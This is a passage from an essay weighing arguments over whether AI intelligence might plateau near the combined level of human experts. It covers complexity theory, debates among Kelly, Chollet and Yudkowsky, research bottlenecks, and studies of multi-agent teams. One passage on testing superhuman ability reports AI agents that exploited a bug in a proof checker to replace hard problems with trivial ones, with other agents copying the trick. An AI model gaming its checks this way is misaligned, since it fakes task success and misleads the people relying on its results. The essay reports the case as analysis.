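Suppose a lock has n switches, opens at only one setting, and gives no clues, so that no amount of intelligence would help to open it. There are 2ⁿ settings, and each extra switch doubles that number. A thousand people who each tried one setting a second, without rest, would need a little over a year to try every setting of 35 switches. A machine that tried 10¹⁵ settings a second would take about as long with 75 switches. The machine is a trillion times faster than the whole group, but in about the same time it can search a lock with only 40 more switches.

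Most problems, unlike this lock, offer clues. If most important problems didn't, even enormous increases in computing power would achieve little. A driver who wants the shortest route that visits 60 cities and returns home, for example, has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes to choose from. No one knows a method that quickly solves every puzzle of this kind, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter, using a program that could rule out huge numbers of routes at once.

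Complexity theory studies how much computation problems require. Its results usually concern the worst case, where a method must work on every version of a problem, including the hardest. A person or machine that needs only a good answer to one version may find it much more easily. For example, programs play chess extremely well even though perfect play is out of reach.

Some theorems also rule out good approximations. In one type of puzzle, each condition in a long list depends on three yes-or-no choices and fails for only one of the eight combinations. If you make every choice by tossing a coin, you satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more on every such puzzle, unless a widely believed conjecture (P ≠ NP) is false. People can therefore already reach this limit on average by tossing a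 coin. But it is also a worst-case limit, and programs regularly solve practical puzzles of this type with millions of choices.

Some supposed limits could also be wrong. A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, holds that the work needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of choices. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. Even a correct refutation would not necessarily make the puzzles easy.

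Two limits from logic don't depend on such conjectures. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. These results would put machines below people only if human thought can do something that no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that it can, but no one has shown that people can reliably solve a problem that computers provably can't.

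### Could people already be at the maximum?

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that people who expect superintelligence assume without evidence that intelligence can grow without limit. No other physical quantity is known to be infinite, so he thinks intelligence probably has a maximum too, and he asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at it.

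A blogger called Kaura replied in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepts that intelligence must be finite but argues that human intelligence stopped where it did for biological reasons that don't apply to machines. Besides the birth canal and the brain's energy needs, which Sotala also mentioned, Kaura gives several others:

- Smaller neurons can sit closer together, which seems to help with complex thought. But human neurons are already close to the size at which random chemical noise makes them fire by mistake.
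- A larger brain needs longer connections, which cost energy and take time to carry signals.
- Evolution can change a brain only by small steps that each help an animal to reproduce, so it can't redesign a poor layout from scratch.
- People evolved in groups, where being likeable enough to benefit from other people's intelligence could pay off better than being more intelligent.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that humans are more likely to be near the minimum intelligence needed for a technological civilisation than near the maximum intelligence possible, because we built one soon, in evolutionary terms, after we became capable of it.

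These arguments explain why individual brains stopped growing, and none of the explanations is that extra intelligence had become useless. They are weaker evidence about the human pool, because a group isn't limited to the size of one skull. Kaura answers that groups waste much of their potential through slow communication and duplicated learning. We also can't use the biological arguments to predict how far machines will get, since computers have problems of their own.

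Kelly's other main argument is that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that can do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel supports this with the "no free lunch" theorems. If every possible sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, every method of guessing the next digit is right half the time on average. A method that does better on some sequences must do worse on others.

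But the world doesn't produce every sequence equally often. The Sun has risen every morning for a very long time, so someone who expects it to rise tomorrow has an advantage over someone who doesn't. Kaura also points to the correlation between people's mental abilities, which would be surprising if each ability came at the expense of the rest. Even if Kelly is right about trade-offs, a set of specialised machines could beat the human pool at one task after another.

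Machines could surpass the combined intelligence of human experts without having unlimited intelligence, which Kelly rightly says no one has shown to be possible. Let L be the highest level of intelligence that any mind could reach, and H the combined level of human experts. The laws of physics are good evidence that L is finite, but the ceiling claim holds only if L is close to H. Showing that requires evidence about both levels.

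The history of steam engines shows what such evidence looks like. The work of the French engineer Sadi Carnot in 1824 led to a formula for the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures in kelvins. For steam at 373 K and surroundings at 300 K, the limit is about 20%. The first widely used steam engines managed about 1%, so they were nowhere near it. Engineers later raised the limit itself by using hotter gases, and the best gas-fired power stations now exceed 60%. For general intelligence, we have neither a usable formula for the limit nor a measurement of the human pool on the same scale.

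The same gap in the argument remains if ability approaches a limit but never reaches it. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power halves the remaining distance to the maximum. Progress would keep slowing, but we couldn't tell from the slowdown alone whether human ability was a tenth of the way to the maximum or nine-tenths.

We can sometimes answer Kelly's question for single tasks. For example, programs play Go better than the best humans, so the best human play is not the limit. Kelly would probably accept this, since he agreed that machines already exceed people in some types of thinking. We don't yet know how many other tasks are like Go.

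### Waiting for experiments

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no one can discover how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and many of them take months or years.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that we ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a little extra intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same. He listed several things that could keep these returns low, including the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, and laws and social rules. Particle physicists, for instance, have many clever theories but too little data to choose between them.

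Amodei still expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. One of his reasons was that good ideas often come long after the facts that make them possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. His forecast is only an informed guess, and his company sells AI. But the CRISPR example shows that experiments don't always cause the delay.

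Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a disease has 1,024 equally likely causes, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes-or-no answer. A researcher who tests one cause at a time needs about 512 experiments on average, which take about 43 years. A researcher who can design each experiment to rule out half the remaining causes needs ten months. No mind running these experiments one at a time could guarantee an answer sooner, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 possibilities.

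This limit is firm, and it applies equally to human groups. How much a machine would gain depends on how well people already choose their experiments. A superintelligence would hardly be faster if people normally rule out half the possibilities each time, but it could save decades if they often test one idea at a time because they can't see how the ideas are related. I think slow experiments are the best practical reason to expect that, in some fields, machines would produce only slightly more results per year than human experts combined, even if the machines were far more intelligent.

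### Data, cost and other frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress from AGI to superintelligence. They consider it an open question how much each matters. Some would limit how intelligent machines become, while others would limit the pace of development.

| Possible friction | What it would hold back | Would it hold back human groups too? |
|---|---|---|
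| Good training data run out | How much machines can learn | Much less, because people learn from far less text |
| Money, chips or energy run short | How large machines become and how many can run | Yes, though people need wages and years of training instead |
| Neural networks are not enough | The abilities of present types of machine | No |
| Research gets harder | The pace of improvement | Yes |
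| Machines can't form new concepts | Their understanding of unfamiliar things | No, since people have formed such concepts |
| No one can test superhuman ability well | How far training can improve machines | Partly, because people also struggle to judge work beyond their own |
| Governments or companies slow development | What developers are allowed to build | No |

Several of these frictions would affect machines far more than people, so they support the ceiling claim better than the speed of light or slow experiments do. But a friction that affects only machines could stop them far below or far above the combined intelligence of human experts, so we still need a reason to expect it to stop them near that level.

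Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Some public collections already contain three trillion tokens, which would take someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day about 200,000 years to get through. A machine that still needed more text couldn't improve further, while a human group could keep learning from much less. But human learning also shows that a mind can learn far more from each word than present models do. Developers can generate other data through simulations and reinforcement learning, though it isn't clear how far these will substitute for human text.

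If computing keeps getting cheaper, human experts won't remain cheaper than equally capable machines for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. Suppose a machine that matched a thousand experts cost $1 billion a year to run, while the experts cost $200,000 each per year, or $200 million in total. The experts would be cheaper at first, but after two years of fourfold declines, the machine would cost $62.5 million a year.

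Making machines more capable takes much more computing power. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one score. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in training computing power raises this score by about 15 points, if the algorithms stay the same. Kelly similarly wrote in 2017 that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but its intelligence was not. Still, the score has kept rising at close to this rate over many orders of magnitude of computing power, with no obvious sign of a plateau. There could still be a plateau in abilities that the tests don't measure.

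Testing superhuman ability may be a harder problem to solve with money. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. If training rewards tricks like this, more training won't make a machine more intelligent. The problem is less serious for some tasks. A proof checker without the bug, for example, would still work on proofs beyond any human's ability.

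### Can AI research speed itself up?

As a field matures, its easier discoveries run out. Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI research will probably become harder too, but they think artificial researchers could make up for it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as they estimate, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. Training that many more human researchers would take far longer. But researchers of either kind would still have to wait for experimental results.

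Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds one:

- The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they put this at about 1.
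- The response of research to AI is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the capabilities index.
- The response of AI to algorithms is about 6.5 index points for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per index point. There is almost no direct evidence about it. As a rough guide, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but expect the gain per point to be rising.

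A result below the threshold is not evidence of a ceiling. Suppose a level A starts at 1 and increases at a rate of √A per year. It grows at 100% a year at first, but after ten years it has reached 36 and grows at only 17% a year. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, yet A eventually passes any level you choose. AI research in such a model would do the same unless something else stopped it. In reality, developers also keep adding computing power and researchers.

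A result above the threshold wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration either. If training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Any further savings have to come from the other step. Some steps also have little room to improve. A process that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed on that chip. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "frontier hardening" for improvements becoming harder as ability rises, and also accounts for the delay before each improvement speeds up research.

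Experiments on AI also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If thousands of brilliant artificial researchers had to share the same chips, most might spend their time waiting, and a thousand human researchers would have to wait too. This bottleneck limits how quickly machines improve, but we can't infer from it the level at which they would stop.

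### Is intelligence still the main gap?

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, believes that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to models greatly surpassing humanity in every field. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports a post Wang wrote shortly after the announcement of the Riemann proof, in which he said the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He argued that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate AI research because it is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.

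Wang's conclusion depends on a single scale of difficulty, on which a mind that can solve the hardest problem can also solve the easier ones. The evidence so far doesn't support such a scale. Superhuman Go programs have lost to an amateur, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were better at engineering than at research. Newer models may do better, but much of AI research lacks the kind of reliable checker that exists for formal proofs.

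His three gaps are also different kinds of limit. "Plumbing" means connecting a model to the data and tools it needs, which affects what it can achieve but not how intelligent it is. Experimentation takes time for people as well as machines. Know-how is harder to separate from intelligence. Legg and Hutter define an intelligent agent as one that learns to do well in unfamiliar environments. If a model lacks know-how only because no one has given it the relevant records, Wang has a point. If it has had the same opportunities to learn as a human newcomer and still can't do the job, the gap is in its intelligence.

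## If intelligence belongs to societies, can machines form better ones?

A newcomer to a job learns from colleagues, and from manuals and tools that were nearly all made by other people. Some critics of superintelligence think most human ability comes from outside the individual brain in this way. If they are right, a machine would have to surpass a whole civilisation to become superintelligent, and being cleverer than any one person might not help it much.

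### How much of human ability comes from culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives many examples in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The Yandruwandha made cakes from a fern called nardoo, so the explorers gathered and ground it. But they seem to have left out steps that make the plant safe to eat, and both men died. They were intelligent and educated, but they lacked a recipe that the Yandruwandha had inherited, probably without knowing why each step mattered.

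Such recipes improve over generations as people copy them, change them slightly and keep the changes that work, a process anthropologists call cumulative culture. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was".

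The size of the population matters too. In a model that Henrich published in 2004, N people all try to copy the most skilled person. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The population's skill then changes in each generation by an average of

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is the typical loss in copying and β measures how much the results vary. If α is 7 and β is 1, a population of 100 loses about 1.8 units of skill per generation, while a population of 1,000 gains about 0.5. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost several kinds of tool after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, though other researchers dispute that explanation.

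### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet used similar facts about culture in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which argues against the runaway improvement that Good expected. His main premises are:

1. Every mind is specialised for certain problems, so no mind is intelligent in general.
2. A mind needs a suitable environment to develop. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human intelligence.
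3. Exceptionally intelligent people don't gain exceptional power over the world, so their circumstances must be what limits them.
4. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and no individual could.
5. A superhuman AI will therefore be no more able than one person to design something better than itself.
6. Systems that improve themselves, including science, run into bottlenecks and progress at a roughly steady pace.

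Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded.

On specialisation, Yudkowsky replies that some methods are more general than others even if none is completely general. One of his examples is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67%. Always predicting a 73% chance of heads works well only for coins with about that bias, while the rule's estimate gradually approaches the true bias of any coin. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, the rule keeps predicting about 50%, whereas a person would soon notice the pattern. People are therefore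 more general than the rule, and a machine could be more general than people.

Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience but sees no evidence that every mind needs decades of it. Human children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop alone.

He also thinks the lives of brilliant people are poor evidence about machines, because human brains are so alike. Nobody has ever had a brain 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't show that no human could.

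The claim about civilisation matters most to whether combined human expertise limits machine intelligence. Chollet accepts that civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any one person. But Yudkowsky argues that to conclude such a brain couldn't improve on itself, Chollet must also assume that no single agent can get much further alone on a problem once civilisation has put a lot of effort into it. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, since it surpassed centuries of shared human study of Go in three days.

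People designed AlphaGo Zero and built its chips, as Chollet could point out, but a machine can still outperform the civilisation that produced it at a task. A better answer would be that Go needs only electricity and computers from the outside world, whereas designing better AI also takes experiments and new hardware. AlphaGo Zero refutes the general rule, but it doesn't show whether AI research is also an exception.

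Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has not accelerated much recently. He blames human institutions and the fact that every new scientist has to learn from scratch what earlier ones knew.

In a November 2025 talk described in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the Microsoft Research economist Glen Weyl went further, saying that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. One of his examples is the Japanese system of *kaizen*, in which factories gave workers selected information about the whole production process so they could improve their own part. No factory can teach every worker everything about making a car, so someone has to guess which information matters most.

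Weyl's institutions are superintelligent only in comparison with individuals. By that standard, people have already built superintelligences, so building another can hardly be impossible. Weyl also thinks AI is less useful and more dangerous when engineers separate it from people. That may be good design advice, but it doesn't imply any level at which machines would stop improving.

### What groups of machines could do differently

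Human ability may depend on groups, but machines can form groups too. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. Each would reduce a difficulty that human groups face.

| Advantage of digital minds | Cost to human groups |
|---|---|
| Exact copying, including memories | Every expert needs years of education |
| Direct sharing of what each copy learns | Members have to put their knowledge into words, and some of it gets lost |
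| Faster thinking | A chain of dependent steps takes a thousand people as long as one |
| Larger working memory | Nobody can hold the whole problem in mind, so the group has to divide it |
| Faster reading and writing | Members spend much of their time keeping up with one another |
| Moving from one computer to another | Knowledge disappears when members retire or die |

Human experts need a lot of time to learn and to share what they know. If it takes 20 years to educate an expert, a thousand experts need 20,000 person-years of education, while a developer can train one model and copy it a thousand times. Suppose each expert then writes a 90,000-word book about what they know. At 250 words a minute, one book takes six hours to read, so each expert would need about three years of full-time reading to finish the other 999. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can take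 in several books in seconds.

Copies of the same model can also share learning in a way people can't. Training changes a model's internal numbers, and identical copies can average their changes, so each copy benefits from the experience of all the others. Genewein and colleagues add that an agent may not be able to learn to make good decisions from another agent's records alone. For instance, if doctors gave a useful drug mostly to their sickest patients, their records could make it look harmful.

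In Henrich's model, perfect copying reduces α to zero, so even a tiny population would never lose a skill. But if every copy behaved identically, β would also be zero and the population would never improve, so a machine culture would still need some members to try different things.

Neil Lawrence thinks slow communication may even have helped people, because saying so little in a given time has forced us to form abstract ideas and detailed models of one another. Machines that can send each other everything may never need to do this. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether training on human text is enough to solve this problem.

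### A thousand people against a thousand copies

As we saw, a thousand people would need just over a year for a project that would take one person ten years, including one year of sequential steps. A thousand copies of a machine that thinks ten times faster than a person would finish it in 37 days, about a hundred times faster than one person. Even a single copy would finish in a year, about three days before the thousand people.

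The advantage shrinks if some of the work is waiting. If half of the sequential year is spent on experiments that nobody can speed up, the thousand copies need about 200 days, so they are less than twice as fast as the thousand people. Yudkowsky similarly guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, AI might progress only 50 times faster.

Adding copies may still fail on a problem that one mind has to grasp as a whole. Yudkowsky's suggestion in Arbital of running one larger mind would matter most on such problems, because hiring more people doesn't enlarge any one person's mind.

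Suppose a thousand experts each know a thousand facts that nobody else knows, and a discovery requires someone to connect two of them. Only 0.1% of the about 500 billion possible pairs are in one person's head. To find any of the others, two people have to talk about the right facts. A mind that knew all million facts could in principle notice any pair, but in practice it might not, since the small model that Abreu and colleagues trained often failed to combine facts from two experts.

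### Do copies make the same mistakes?

Copies of a model that share a blind spot are worth less than the same number of independent experts. Repeated estimates from one person have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites research showing that averaging them helps less than averaging estimates from different people.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people each pull a rope less hard in a group than alone. After 30 copies of a small language model debated difficult science questions, their answers were about as varied as 1.15 independent answers. On school mathematics, the figure was 1.79 after a debate, but 6.1 when each copy checked only its own work.

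Low variety isn't always bad, because 30 correct copies would also agree. But after debating the science questions, all 30 copies gave the same wrong answer 48% of the time, compared with 35% when they worked alone. No voting method can recover the right answer when none of the copies gave it. The model was small, with only seven billion adjustable numbers. Stronger models would presumably get more of these questions right, though their copies might still share the remaining mistakes.

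Using models from different companies can help, but how much depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. When designing drug-like molecules, models tended to do well where others did badly, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.45. When finding a short route through 100 cities, they tended to succeed and fail together, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.50. *Shared Item-Level Error* also cites studies in which the errors of more capable models were more strongly correlated. If that continues, it may become harder to find models that make different errors as models improve.

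Communication can make a group less varied and also worse at choosing. *The Interaction Tax* tested a method in which agents review and refine one another's solutions. On the route problem, this method produced routes 5% to 7% longer than the best of several independent attempts. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of language models scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents compromised when they should have deferred to the expert, and larger teams compromised more. However, compromising did protect teams against members who tried to mislead them.

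*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) concludes that gains come from independent lines of reasoning, so adding identical agents soon stops helping. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests creating more variety, for example by giving agents different tools and having them search for evidence separately. But identical copies can share what they learn most directly, so adding variety to make them less likely to repeat each other's mistakes also gives up some of the advantage of copying.

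A group of machines with highly correlated errors could still beat a human group if each machine were accurate enough. Suppose the errors of a thousand human experts have a correlation of 0.2, and those of a thousand copies of a machine have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the experts' estimates is then about as accurate as averaging those of five independent experts, while averaging the copies' estimates is about as accurate as averaging those of two independent copies. The copies' average would still be more accurate than the experts' if each copy's typical error were less than 63% of a human expert's. Nobody has measured these correlations for unsolved research problems, for people or for machines.

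### Where extra agents help and where they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task. They tested four types of team. In one, the agents worked separately and the system joined their results. In the other three, the agents answered to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. They used OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models and gave each team the same total computation as a single agent.

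| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with the best type of team | Change with the worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to a single agent's success rate, so the best teams raised success at financial analysis from 35% to 63%. Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

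Financial analysis suited teams because it divides easily. One agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could build a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. Teams split this into three jobs, in which one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the only necessary work.

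Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. By then there was less to gain, but coordinating still took effort. A single agent keeps its whole history in one memory, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's argument for one larger mind.

The study fixed the total amount of computation and tested whether dividing it among several agents helps. It did not test how much a team gains when each new member adds computing power, as a new human expert adds another brain. The researchers also used models from 2025 and at most 100 problems per test, with only 20 for the software and command-line tasks.

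Studies of larger teams suggest that the work of coordination soon offsets the benefit of adding members. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents developed applications, and each agent had to process the least text when the team had about eight agents. That measures how much processing the work took, though, and a larger team might have produced a better application. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that teams of language models have the same problems as networks of computers, such as waiting for the slowest member and working from conflicting versions of the same information. It also gives examples of success, including the design of new nanobodies, small proteins similar to antibodies.

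Developers have used much larger groups on mathematics. OpenAI reportedly ran 10,000 systems in parallel on the Navier–Stokes problem. Proofs suit large groups because a verifier can pick out one correct proof among thousands of failures. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of the 10,000 would almost certainly succeed. But all 10,000 could fail if the systems tried the same bad idea. We can't tell how much the group's size contributed to OpenAI's result without a comparison with fewer systems.

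### Societies of agents

Evans and colleagues expect the next large advance in intelligence to come from societies of people and AI agents. In their *Science* essay, they argue that earlier advances, such as language and writing, also came from new ways of combining minds. They reject the idea of a single giant mind that improves itself, so they share much of Chollet's view of intelligence. But they still predict an intelligence explosion, which they think will be social.

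Their evidence includes reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, simulate debates between different points of view, and that this helps explain their accuracy on hard problems. Developers had not trained them to do this. This kind of internal conversation becomes more common when reinforcement learning rewards a model only for correct answers. In their essay, Evans and colleagues also imagine agents that copy themselves, give each copy a different subtask and combine the results.

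In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme replies that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. He points to diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with the size of the group. He suggests that the two forces may now cancel out, in which case neither people nor agents trained on their knowledge would get much further, but he says nobody knows whether this is true. He also distrusts all analogies with human society, including his own, because AI may soon develop in ways that have little to do with how people live together.

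His balance of forces would be a real ceiling at about the present level of human knowledge. The Riemann proof is evidence against such a ceiling in mathematics, because a person and a machine got well beyond that level. Other fields may have more collective stupidity and fewer ways to correct it.

Evans and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of the societies they expect. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Moltbook when it had more than two million agents by posting 2,158 very hard exam questions there. About 98.4% got no replies. On the 35 questions that did, the discussions as a whole reached the right answer three times (8.6%), while two leading models working alone got five (14.3%) and seven (20%) right. These counts are very small.

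The agents also failed at much easier tasks. Li and colleagues started 50 threads in which agents only had to read the last number in a sequence and post the next one. Thirty-five threads got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies in the others continued the sequence correctly. In a third test, the researchers spread the facts needed for a simple arithmetic problem across several comments. Most of these posts also went unanswered, but agents that tried to solve the problem were right 11 times out of 12.

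The agents could therefore combine information but rarely did. Nobody had given them a shared goal or a reason to answer strangers. Two million people in the same situation might not have done much better, whereas the human pool is well organised by definition. The experiment is good evidence that large numbers alone don't produce collective intelligence, but it doesn't show what a well-organised society of agents could do.

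### Does the social view support a ceiling?

Chollet and Henrich give good reasons to think that a brain without a culture can't achieve much. But machines learn from human books, use human tools and work inside human companies, so they can begin with much of what civilisation has accumulated. Human scientists begin the same way and can still add something new.

The social view implies a ceiling only if groups of machines can't work better than groups of people. In the experiments on agent teams, current agents often divide work badly, repeat one another's mistakes and compromise when they should follow an expert. Human groups also divide work badly and share mistakes, but people have spent centuries developing institutions to limit the damage. Developers have been organising teams of language models for only a few years.

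Most of these experiments compare a team of machines with a single machine, and none compares a team of machines with a well-organised team of human experts. A team of machines could do worse than its best member and still beat the pooled human experts, if that member were good enough. Genewein and colleagues, who work for a company that builds AI, think it is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when it works in groups.

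The best groups may contain both people and machines, as Weyl and Evans expect. Such a group could go far beyond what people can do together without AI. Whether that would refute the ceiling claim depends on what the people contribute. If the group did just as well without them, the machines alone would have surpassed what people can do together, but if it did much worse, people would still be supplying something the machines lacked.
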